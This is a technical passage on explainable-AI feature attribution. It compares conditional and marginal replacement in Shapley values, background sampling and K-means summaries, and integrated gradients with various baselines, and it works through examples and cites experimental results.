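**Matching rows.** For each coalition, this method averages the model's outputs over the training rows that agree with $x$ on every present feature. Every input is a real row, so the model only has to run once per training row. The method works when there are a few features with a few possible values each. It breaks down for continuous features, because two rows rarely share a value. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no other row shares any value with $x$, any one feature is enough to identify $x$, so whichever feature joins first gets the whole difference from the average. Each feature is equally likely to join first, so they all get the same attribution. If a model's average output is 154 and its output for one patient is 254, each of ten features gets 10, whatever the model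 does with them. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting values as equal if they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the attributions depended on the width.

**Weighting rows.** Aas and colleagues instead give more weight to rows whose present features are close to those of $x$, or assume a known form for the distribution. If the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the absent features have the conditional mean

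$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

and one draws $K$ fill-ins around it for every coalition.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tests two neural networks for handling absent features. The first, a generator, produces plausible values for the absent features, and the model then runs on them. The second, a surrogate, receives inputs with some features masked out and learns to predict $f(x)$ directly, so once trained it needs only one call per coalition. The paper scores each method by the mean squared error between $v(S)$ and $f(x)$. On survey data about drug use, where the lowest possible error could be calculated as 0.0436, marginal replacement scored 0.0634, the generator 0.0536 and the surrogate 0.0441. The surrogate also beat the generator on the three other data sets. Unlike the generator,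 which depends only on the data, the surrogate has to be retrained for each new model.

For the product $x_1x_2$, conditional and marginal replacement happen to give the same values, 0.25 for each feature. But the two rules can differ greatly when a model ignores one of two correlated features. An example is $f=x_1$ at the input $(2,2)$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and both have a mean of 0.

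| Features present | Output, marginal replacement | Output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |
| **attributions** | **(2, 0)** | **(1, 1)** |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ is present and $x_1$ is absent. Marginal replacement fills in $x_1$ with values that average 0. Conditional replacement fills in $x_1=2$, because $x_2=2$ implies it. Either feature alone is then enough to determine the output, so whichever joins first is credited with 2 and the other with 0.

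The same reasoning applies to any number of copies. If the table has ten identical columns and the model reads only one of them, conditional replacement gives each column an attribution of 0.2. The attribution of the column the model uses therefore depends on how many redundant columns the table contains.

### Whether an unused feature should get credit

Sundararajan and Najmi regard $(1,1)$ as a mistake. They prove with a small example that conditional replacement can violate the dummy condition. The model is $f=y^2$, and the data also has a column $x$ that the model does not use. Nearly all rows are $(x,y)=(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, in equal numbers, so the average output is 2.5. A tiny fraction of rows are $(5,5)$, and one of those is the input, with an output of 25. Since $x=5$ occurs only with $y=5$, knowing either feature is enough to predict 25. Conditional replacement therefore splits the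 gap of 22.5 equally, giving the unused column $x$ 11.25. Marginal replacement gives $x$ zero and $y$ the whole 22.5.

The theorem behind Shapley values still holds here, but it applies to $v$. Under conditional replacement, $v$ depends on the data as well as the model, and knowing $x$ changes $v$.

Demand monotonicity fails for the same reason. In another of their examples, the model is $100x+y$ and the rows $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x=1$ raises the output from 100 to 101, but the attribution of $y$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only when $x=1$ in these data, so $y=0$ indicates a high output. Somebody who reads the attributions as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output.

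They also report a failure of linearity, which is less convincing. They compare a model of both columns that returns $y^2+x$ with two single-column models, $y^2$ on $y$ alone and $x$ on $x$ alone. If all three calculations include both columns, the attributions do add up, since each feature gets 11.25 for $y^2$, 2 for $x$ and 13.25 for the sum. The example shows instead that adding an unused column to the table can halve the attribution of $y$.

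Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in a real model. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression over a year. The training method dropped seven of the ten features, keeping only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional replacement still gave the seven unused features non-zero attributions, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. These non-zero attributions may partly come from estimating the conditional distribution by matching rows, which works poorly on data with few patients and many distinct values. Estimation error can't explain the $y^2$ example, where the distribution is known exactly.

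Frye and colleagues accept that conditional replacement credits features that don't appear in the model's formula. In their view, it measures how much the model depends on the information in a feature, and a copy of a feature contains the same information as the original. Crediting such features is therefore a defect only if one wants to explain the formula rather than the information behind the output.

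### The causal argument for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the question as one about causes. They separate a fact about a person, such as income, from the number that somebody enters in the income field. In the real world, income goes along with education, age and much else. But when somebody types a different number into the income field, the other fields stay as they were. Asking what the income field contributes to the output therefore means setting that field and leaving the other fields to vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that somebody has set rather than observed, this is

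$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\,]=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is marginal replacement. They conclude that the SHAP software had been computing the right quantity all along, although Lundberg and Lee had presented it as an approximation to something else, and that people who "improve" it with conditional replacement make it worse.

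The argument seems right for what happens inside the computer, but some users care about causes outside it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports that people use "interventional" for Shapley values that explain only the prediction algorithm and ignore real-world causal links among the features. It reserves "causal" for Shapley values that fill in absent features with the values they would take if somebody changed the present ones. Suppose again that $f=x_1$ and the two features are equal. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then changing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ alone and the attributions are $(2,0)$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then changing $x_2$ also changes the output, and the attributions are $(1,1)$. This method requires a diagram of which features cause which, and few people who explain a model have one.

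Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models with weights $\alpha_j$, taking $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct attribution. In 1,000 runs each with three and with ten simulated features, and another 1,000 on smartphone measurements, marginal replacement came closer to this value than conditional replacement. But this formula is exactly what marginal replacement gives for a linear model, so the experiments could hardly have come out differently. The squared-error scores of Frye and colleagues favour conditional replacement for a similar reason, because the conditional average by definition minimises them. Neither result is evidence for which rule is right, though both tests are useful for checking how well somebody has carried out a rule.

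### Inputs that could not exist

The best argument against marginal replacement is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a loan model that uses both an applicant's age and a life stage derived from it. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, marginal replacement combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older", and life stage came out as the most important feature. Such combinations don't occur in the training data, so the model's output on them may not make sense.

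Frye and colleagues tested how much harm this can do with a model that detects outliers. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value from the rest. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so even with hardly any noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

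This happens because half of the background rows have the opposite hidden value. Filling in absent features from one of them mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which is exactly what the model detects, so the method creates outliers while explaining one. This is strong evidence against marginal replacement for models that detect whether features fit together. But Frye and colleagues generated the data themselves and could compute the conditional distribution exactly. In practice one has to estimate it, and Lee and colleagues point out that errors in the estimate carry over directly into the attributions.

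Their own method is a compromise that enforces only the rules that hold without exception in the database, such as age determining life stage, and otherwise fills in values as marginal replacement does. For the 35-year-old, life stage dropped from 0.23 to zero and age became the most important feature. The method removes the impossible inputs but doesn't settle the dispute about copies. If each of two columns determines the other, the rule forces them to agree, and the result for $f=x_1$ is $(1,1)$ again. A zero for life stage could also mislead if the model does use that column.

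Frye and colleagues also think that models giving identical outputs on all real data should have the same explanation. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ are two such models, and both return 2 for the input $(2,2)$. Marginal replacement gives $(2,0)$ for the first and $(22,-20)$ for the second, while conditional replacement gives $(1,1)$ for both. An engineer might disagree with Frye and colleagues, because if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two sensors and one fails, the second model's output can be off by ten times the error, and only marginal replacement would have revealed this risk.

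### Auditing a model for a sensitive feature

The same disagreement matters more when the feature is a person's sex. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They then trained it further, penalizing changes in its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. With marginal replacement, the average attribution of sex across the data set fell to zero for the new network, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

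They conclude that marginal replacement can hide a model's bias. But the penalty had trained the network to ignore the sex column, so a value of zero is correct for that column. The penalty barely changed the predictions, however, probably because other columns reveal a person's sex, or because the original network had made little use of it. An auditor who saw only the zero might wrongly conclude that the model's decisions had nothing to do with sex.

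Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake. If a bank obeys a law against using a certain feature, that feature may still get a large attribution under conditional replacement, which would make the bank look guilty. Both concerns are reasonable. Marginal replacement shows whether changing the entry would change the decision, while conditional replacement shows whether the entry helps to predict the decision. An audit usually needs both. Computing them takes little computation for linear models, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports them side by side for four prediction tasks based on US census data.

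### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is better in general. Marginal replacement is "true to the model" because it credits only the features that the model uses. Conditional replacement is "true to the data" because it respects the correlations among features. In their tests on linear models, attributions from marginal replacement were the better guide for changing the model's prediction. On gene activity data, conditional replacement found more of the features that truly affected the outcome when the model was sparse, meaning one that keeps only a few features. This makes sense because a sparse model may keep one of several correlated genes more or less arbitrarily, and conditional replacement spreads the credit to the others.

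They also found that marginal replacement recovers more of the true features when the model spreads its weights over correlated features than when it is sparse. A scientist can therefore avoid estimating a conditional distribution by choosing a different model, but somebody who has to explain an existing model can't.

Experiments on linear models do not test the main objection to marginal replacement, because a linear model behaves predictably on impossible inputs and a neural network may not. The advice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* therefore seems sound where features are only mildly correlated or the model is simple. For a complex model with strongly correlated features, marginal replacement may not be true to the model in any useful sense, because many of the outputs it averages come from inputs the model will never receive.

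Frye and colleagues ran a related test that supports conditional replacement for questions about data. They used ten survey answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers. The Shapley values they computed from these models' accuracies agreed with the results of applying conditional replacement to the original model alone. Conditional replacement can therefore show which features are predictive without training a thousand models, but the original model may not use those features.

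Reporting correlated features as a group, as Aas and colleagues recommend, often avoids the problem. Both rules give the copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ a combined contribution of 2. They differ only in how they divide it, and a reader who knows that the columns are duplicates may not need that division.

### How many background rows

The error from drawing background rows at random shrinks with the square root of their number, so going from 100 rows to 1,600 cuts it to about a quarter. Features with similar attributions can still change rank from run to run.

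Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens with 100 rows, the number that tutorials for the SHAP software commonly use. They explained the same models' predictions five times, each with a new random background sample, and compared every pair of runs. The numbers here are for a transformer network trained on tables.

For the credit model with ten features, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The background rows caused all of this variation, because the calculation covered every coalition. The top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. On a smaller data set of loan applicants in Germany, the most important feature changed in only 4.4% of comparisons. Even there, one applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94 got two explanations with no top-three features in common.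 The sizes of the attributions changed little throughout, so someone who checks only the sizes could miss a change in the order.

The right number of rows therefore depends on the model. It is reasonable to start with 100, draw a second sample, and add rows until the features one intends to report stay the same. If the training set is small, one can use all of it. The disagreement disappeared when Hwang and colleagues did this with 313 rows of diabetes data.

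Conditional replacement also has this problem, because its estimates rely on random draws too. On the same diabetes data, the most important feature changed in 5% to 6% of comparisons with conditional replacement, and in 7% to 9% with marginal replacement and 100 background rows.

### Why a K-means summary is a different baseline

To save model calls, many people replace the background data with a K-means summary, which groups similar rows into $K$ clusters and uses the centre of each cluster in place of its members. In the version that Hwang and colleagues tested, the software rounds each value in a centre to the nearest value that occurs in that column, but the resulting row may still not match any row in the data.

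K-means can reproduce the attributions from the full training set less accurately than random rows do, even though its attributions are nearly the same on every run. For a decision tree trained on the credit data, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from those of the full training set in 89% of cases with K-means and 6% with random rows.

The product $x_1x_2$ shows why. With the rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, one cluster and no rounding, the summary is $(0.5,0.5)$ and each feature gets 0.375 every time. The full data give 0.25. A single random row gives either 0.5 or 0, but the average over many draws is 0.25. Random rows therefore give a noisy estimate of the attributions for the full data. A K-means summary replaces the full data with a different comparison population, the cluster centres. Its attributions are stable, so repeating the calculation doesn't show that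 they differ from those for the full data.

More clusters bring the summary closer to the data, and the two are the same once every distinct row has its own cluster. For a linear model, the summary doesn't change the Shapley values if the centres are not rounded and each is weighted by the size of its cluster, because the average of the centres then equals the average of the data. Kernel SHAP weights the centres this way. Hwang and colleagues note that Permutation SHAP, another estimator in the same software, does not, so it counts a cluster of ten unusual rows as much as a cluster of a thousand ordinary ones.

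Users who need fewer rows can do better by selecting real rows that represent the data well, as a method called Compress Then Explain does. On the credit data, it reduced disagreement about the most important feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of comparisons. For the decision tree, however, its top three features differed from those of the full training set in 16% of cases, which was no closer than random rows. A background sample of real rows can still distort the result if it is skewed, for example if it contains mostly wealthy people and the model predicts who will repay a loan.

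## Integrated gradients: where the path starts

Shapley-value methods only need to run the model. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, so it needs a model with useful gradients. Most neural networks have them, but decision trees don't, because their output is flat except where it jumps at a threshold.

### Why one gradient is not enough

In a linear model, weight times value is a natural measure of a feature's contribution. For neural networks, people often replace the weight with the gradient at the input. This fails when the output has levelled off. The earlier example $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ is flat beyond $x=1$, so its gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the feature gets no credit, even though nothing else could have raised the output. This violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which is that if the input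 and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

This levelling off, called saturation, is common in image classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues showed it in Inception V4, a network that classified over 80% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. They fed it blends of a baseline image and a photograph and plotted its output for the correct class. The output climbed steeply while the blend was still mostly baseline, then barely changed. A gradient at the finished photograph is therefore taken after the output has levelled off, so it misses the pixels that produced the prediction.

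### From the path to the attributions

Let $\gamma(\alpha)=x'+\alpha(x-x')$ be the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. As $\alpha$ grows, feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i-x'_i$. The chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f(\gamma(\alpha))=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ turns the left side into $f(x)-f(x')$. On the right, each feature's term becomes

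$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

which is its integrated gradient. Completeness thus follows directly from the derivation. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is one half, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1.

The same argument works for a curved path, which would give different attributions with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always satisfies symmetry, an axiom that Baseline Shapley also satisfies.

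### The sum and the number of steps

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\phi_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point takes one gradient calculation, which covers all the features at once. For example, for $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the input $(5,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, both gradients equal $108\alpha^2$ at the fraction $\alpha$ of the path, and their average over the path is 36. The exact attributions are therefore 180 and 36, which add up to the output, 216. The table gives the total attribution for different numbers of points, both with the formula above and with each gradient taken at the middle of its step instead of the end.

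| Steps | Total, end of each step | Total, middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 648 | 162 |
| 20 | 232.5 | 215.9 |
| 100 | 219.3 | 216.0 |
| 300 | 217.1 | 216.0 |

With 20 points at the ends of the steps, the completeness check shows a gap of 8%. Adding points reduces the gap, and so does moving them to the middle of the steps, which helps a great deal on a smooth function like this one. Sundararajan and colleagues usually used 20 to 300 steps, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500.

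They suggest judging the error against the size of the output. This can be too lenient when the outputs on the input and the baseline are close. In the climate example, the outputs for 2022 and 2025 differed by only 0.3°C, so an error of 0.15°C would be 1% of the output but half of the difference being attributed.

Errors in different attributions can also cancel. Let $f=x_1^2-x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The exact attributions are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, which still sum to zero, so the check passes although both attributions are double the exact values. It is safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the attributions change.

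*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) points out that multiplying each feature by the gradient at the input is integrated gradients with one step and a baseline of zero. Anyone who uses this method has therefore chosen a baseline, perhaps without meaning to. Higgs and colleagues show that, in the raw units of the simple chaotic system their network forecasts, zero is an equilibrium so unstable that the system never visits it. The attributions then explain a departure from a state that doesn't occur. Standardising the inputs makes zero the average state instead.

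### Features that equal their baseline value

Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, because of the factor $x_i-x'_i$, however many steps are used. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this on Inception V4 with an interactive picture that lets the reader pick any colour from a photograph as the baseline. Pixels of that colour then stay dark in the attribution map, even where they are part of the object.

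This fits the definition, since a baseline value is supposed to mean that the feature is absent, and an absent feature should get no credit. But a reader may wrongly conclude from a dark patch of the map that the model ignored those pixels. Suppose a model detects an edge between two neighbouring pixels by computing $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the input has a white pixel next to a black one, the output is 1.

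| Baseline for both pixels | Output on baseline | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| white | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model uses the two pixels in the same way, yet a black baseline gives all the credit to the white pixel and a white baseline gives it all to the black one. A mid-grey baseline splits the credit evenly here, but would give none to mid-grey pixels. XRAI, a method that assigns importance to regions of an image, averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline, which also gives each pixel half.

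All three baselines have an output of zero, so checking for a neutral output would not have separated them. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, found the same with a real network. They explained a ResNet50 classifier's output for a photograph of a toucan, a bird with black and nearly white areas, from five baselines: black, white, the zero input after normalisation, uniform noise and a heavily blurred copy. The probability of "toucan" was below 0.5% on every baseline, so the attributions in each map added up to almost the same total, but the maps still looked different.

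Sundararajan and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly so that a classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. The picture would then have the neutral output required of a baseline for explaining an elephant, but the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also ask that a baseline contain no signal. This rules out the microscope, but it doesn't settle the choice among black, white and grey images, which all arguably contain no signal.

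### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$. It averages the integrated gradients over baselines drawn from $D$:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Computing a full path for every baseline would be expensive. The formula allows a shortcut, because the position on the path is just one more thing to average over. One draws a baseline $x'^{j}$ and a random position $\alpha^j$ together, takes one gradient there, and repeats this $k$ times:

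$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(x_i-x'^{j}_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'^{j}+\alpha^j(x-x'^{j})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Thus 500 gradient evaluations can cover 500 baselines with one point each, instead of one baseline with 500 points. The attributions sum to the model's output on the input minus its average output over $D$, apart from sampling error.

That error shrinks slowly. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needed more samples than integrated gradients to reach its correct total. A linear model shows why. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients is exact after one step, but expected gradients still has to average over the differences among the baselines. For a feature with weight 1 whose baseline values have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.1 after 100 draws and about 0.045 after 500. Sturmfels and colleagues consider it subjective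 whether avoiding blindness to one colour justifies the slower convergence.

An experiment with altered handwritten digits shows the benefit. The brightness of each image's top left corner encoded the digit, from 0 for a zero to 255 for a nine. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate. Expected gradients, with training images as baselines, attributed its predictions to the corner, and removing the corner patch from test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a map of the digit's outline that people would find more convincing. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would have wrongly given the corner no attribution for the digit zero, because the corner is black in those images.

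$D$ still has to be chosen, which is the same choice as picking the population for a background sample. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, just as marginal replacement averages Baseline Shapley. When training photographs serve as baselines, the model also processes blends of two photographs, which look like double exposures and lie outside its training data.

### The likeness to SmoothGrad

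SmoothGrad is a popular way to make attribution maps less speckled. It computes attributions for many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and averages them. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that it resembles expected gradients when the baselines are noisy copies of the input. If the baseline is $x'=x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, then $x-x'=-\varepsilon$, and the point at position $\alpha$ on the path is $x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. The table compares what each method averages.

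| Method | Quantity averaged |
|---|---|
| Expected gradients, Gaussian baselines | $-\varepsilon_i\,\dfrac{\partial f(x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}$ |
| SmoothGrad, gradient times input | $(x_i+\varepsilon_i)\,\dfrac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}$ |

(Their article prints the expected-gradients formula without the minus sign, which would reverse every attribution. Its maps show absolute values, so they would look the same either way.)

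SmoothGrad takes its gradient at the noisy copy, whereas expected gradients takes it at a point anywhere between the noisy copy and the input. What each method multiplies the gradient by matters more. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the noise averages out and SmoothGrad gives $w_ix_i$, the correct attribution for a baseline of zero. Expected gradients gives zero to every feature, because the baselines scatter evenly around the input and the differences between input and baseline average to zero. The two methods can therefore produce similar-looking maps of an image while measuring different things.

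Sturmfels and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, an explanation for the smoothness. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so a network can rely on one pixel and neglect those around it. Independent noise on each pixel disrupts this similarity, which may spread the attribution across the neighbouring pixels.

### The diagonal and the corners

Someone who has settled on a baseline must still choose between integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley, which can divide the same total differently. With $n$ features, the inputs that mix baseline and actual values are the $2^n$ corners of a box, with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Baseline Shapley follows the edges from the baseline to the input, changing one feature at a time, and averages over every order of changing the features. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from the baseline to the input.

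Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values to integrated gradients with a thought experiment. They cut each feature's change into $m$ equal pieces, treat every piece as a separate player, and compute Shapley values for all the pieces. As $m$ grows, the path traced by adding the pieces in random order stays closer to the diagonal, so for a smooth function the result approaches integrated gradients.

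For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(5,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, Baseline Shapley again gives each feature one half, and integrated gradients again gives all the credit to the feature with the smaller value, here $x_2$. If each feature instead moves from its baseline value to its input value in two equal steps, the Shapley share of $x_1$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It is 1/4 with three steps and 1/5 with four, and it approaches the integrated gradients value of 0 as the number of steps grows.

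From the baseline $(10,10)$, the output falls from 10 to 1, so the attributions must sum to −9. Changing $x_1$ alone lowers the output to 5, and changing $x_2$ alone lowers it to 1. Therefore $x_1$ contributes −5 if it changes first and 0 if it changes second, an average of −2.5. In the same two cases, $x_2$ contributes −9 and −4, an average of −6.5. Along the whole diagonal, $x_2$ is again the smaller value.

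| Baseline | Total to divide | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (10, 10) | −9 | (−2.5, −6.5) | (0, −9) |

In this example, moving the baseline changes the signs, sizes and ratio of the Shapley values, whereas integrated gradients gives all the attribution, negative or positive, to $x_2$ both times. Sundararajan and Najmi do not consider either answer obviously better. If the two features are supplies of parts and the output is the number of finished products, integrated gradients identifies the bottleneck. Baseline Shapley also reflects the fall in the other supply from 10 to 5, which would have mattered if the bottleneck had been elsewhere.

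Demand monotonicity and proportionality are the axioms that distinguish the methods. Integrated gradients breaks demand monotonicity on this same function, because raising a feature can lower its attribution even though the output never falls. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(0.9,1)$, it attributes the whole output of 0.9 to $x_1$. If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, $x_2$ becomes the smaller value and the attribution of $x_1$ drops to 0. Under baseline Shapley, the attribution of $x_1$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5. The drop to 0 would be a serious defect in a letter to a loan applicant, who could raise their income and then be told that it contributed nothing to the decision.

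Proportionality requires that, when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions be proportional to the features' values. Sundararajan and Najmi use the cube of the sum from the step-count example, again at $(5,1)$. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, because the output is 125 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 216 with both. Each unit of $x_1$ thus gets 34 and each unit of $x_2$ gets 46, although the output depends only on the total number of units.

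This matters when the division into columns is arbitrary. If a table stored the 5 units of $x_1$ as five columns of 1, Baseline Shapley would give each column 36, for a total of 180. Integrated gradients gives a total of 180 however the table is laid out. It is therefore safer for quantities like spending split over several accounts. Baseline Shapley is safer where people will act on a single feature and expect its credit to change accordingly.

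The routes also differ in how much computation they need and which inputs they pass through. Baseline Shapley runs the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline, such as a photograph with scattered black pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that inputs so unlike the training data might distort the attributions. With a black baseline, the diagonal contains only darker versions of the photograph. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, Baseline Shapley needs 10,000 model calls for one ordering of the pixels, and a good estimate takes many orderings.

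Schut and colleagues built a method that interpolates between Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. It puts the features in a random order, divides that order into groups, and moves one group at a time from baseline to input along a straight line. Groups of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and a single group of all the features gives integrated gradients. On a ResNet50, one pass took 696 seconds with ordinary Baseline Shapley and 0.23 seconds with eight groups.

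They also measured how far integrated gradients is from Baseline Shapley on small pictures of clothing, using 10,000 random orders to approximate Baseline Shapley as a reference. With eight or more groups, the new method came very close to the reference. With one group, which gives integrated gradients, the squared error was always above 1.1. A blank map of zeros scores 1 on this scale, so by this measure it was closer to the reference than integrated gradients was. The close agreement in the climate example therefore did not carry over to this image classifier.

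### Building baselines from coalitions

Several researchers have tried to make integrated gradients depend less on a single hand-picked baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, object that a baseline with zero output may not be unique. Their example is $x^3-6x^2+11x-6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. This function has only one feature, so completeness gives that feature the same attribution from any of the three baselines. The choice can matter only when the total is divided among several features.

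Shapley Integrated Gradients builds a set of baselines that imitate coalitions. It cuts the image into blocks and pastes a random selection of them into a default image. It then computes integrated gradients from this partial image to the full one, and averages over many such partial images. Blocks already present equal their baseline values and receive zero attribution, so each run divides the remaining gain among the missing blocks. The method is meant to approximate only the relative sizes of the Shapley values.

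The printed procedure does not match its accompanying proof, which relies on Shapley values giving every coalition size the same total weight. The algorithm instead picks a size with probability proportional to the weight of a single coalition of that size, which strongly favours very small and very large coalitions. With nine blocks, about 42% of the baselines would be the default image and another 42% would be the photograph with one block missing, instead of 11% each.

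Liu and colleagues first tested the method on small grid-world games in which the players are an agent's moves and the true Shapley values are known. With 12 and 20 players, its ranking of the players was closer to the true one than the rankings from random, zero or mean baselines. They also removed the highest-ranked pixels from 500 photographs and measured the classifier's accuracy, and on this test the method performed about the same as zero and mean baselines. If the experiment followed the printed algorithm, this is unsurprising, because many of the method's baselines were just the default image. The user still has to choose that default image, the block size and the number of baselines.

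### Starting from a neutral prediction

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify the prediction at the far end of the path and use the model to find the input. Like Tan, who searched for an input with maximum entropy, they take "no information" to mean that every class has the same probability. The path starts at the photograph and moves towards this uniform prediction in several stages.

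First, the method plans a series of intermediate predictions between the model's actual prediction $p$ and the uniform one $q$. It uses the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart:

$$\sqrt{p(\alpha)}=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q},\qquad \cos\theta=\sum_c\sqrt{p_cq_c}$$

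The square roots apply to each class separately. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway point is about 0.72 and 0.28, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 for the plain average. Next, the method alters the photograph step by step so that the model's prediction follows the plan, limiting how much both the prediction and the image change at each step. Finally, it adds up the gradients of the class score along the altered images and reverses the sign, so that the attributions run from the end point to the photograph.

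This approach risks the microscope problem that Sundararajan and colleagues described, because invisible changes to an image can make a classifier's prediction neutral while the object is still visible. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore add terms that favour smooth changes. Without these terms, the changes were speckled and the scores fell on most of their tests.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Its clearest advantage was on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the model's confidence. FRInGe had the best average on this test for five of the six classifiers. On Inception-v3 it scored 0.761, against 0.673 for integrated gradients. On the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, the best of the other ten methods was Blur Integrated Gradients, whose path gradually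 sharpens a blurred image. It scored 0.758 on insertion for Inception-v3, against 0.709 for FRInGe. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that Blur Integrated Gradients may have done well partly because the tests used blurring as the fill-in value.

The method removes the need to pick a baseline image, but the user must still set the strength of the smoothing and the limits on each step. The results were most sensitive to the smoothing and to the limit on how far the image may move. The path may also stop before the prediction is uniform, in which case the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the original image and its output where the path stopped. Users should therefore check the final image and its prediction, as they would with any baseline. Aiming for a uniform prediction is also a choice, and Martino and Tschiatschek mention a tie between two classes as an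 alternative. A uniform prediction doesn't guarantee that evidence is missing, as the picture of both a cat and a dog shows, and a model that predicts a quantity has no classes to make equal.

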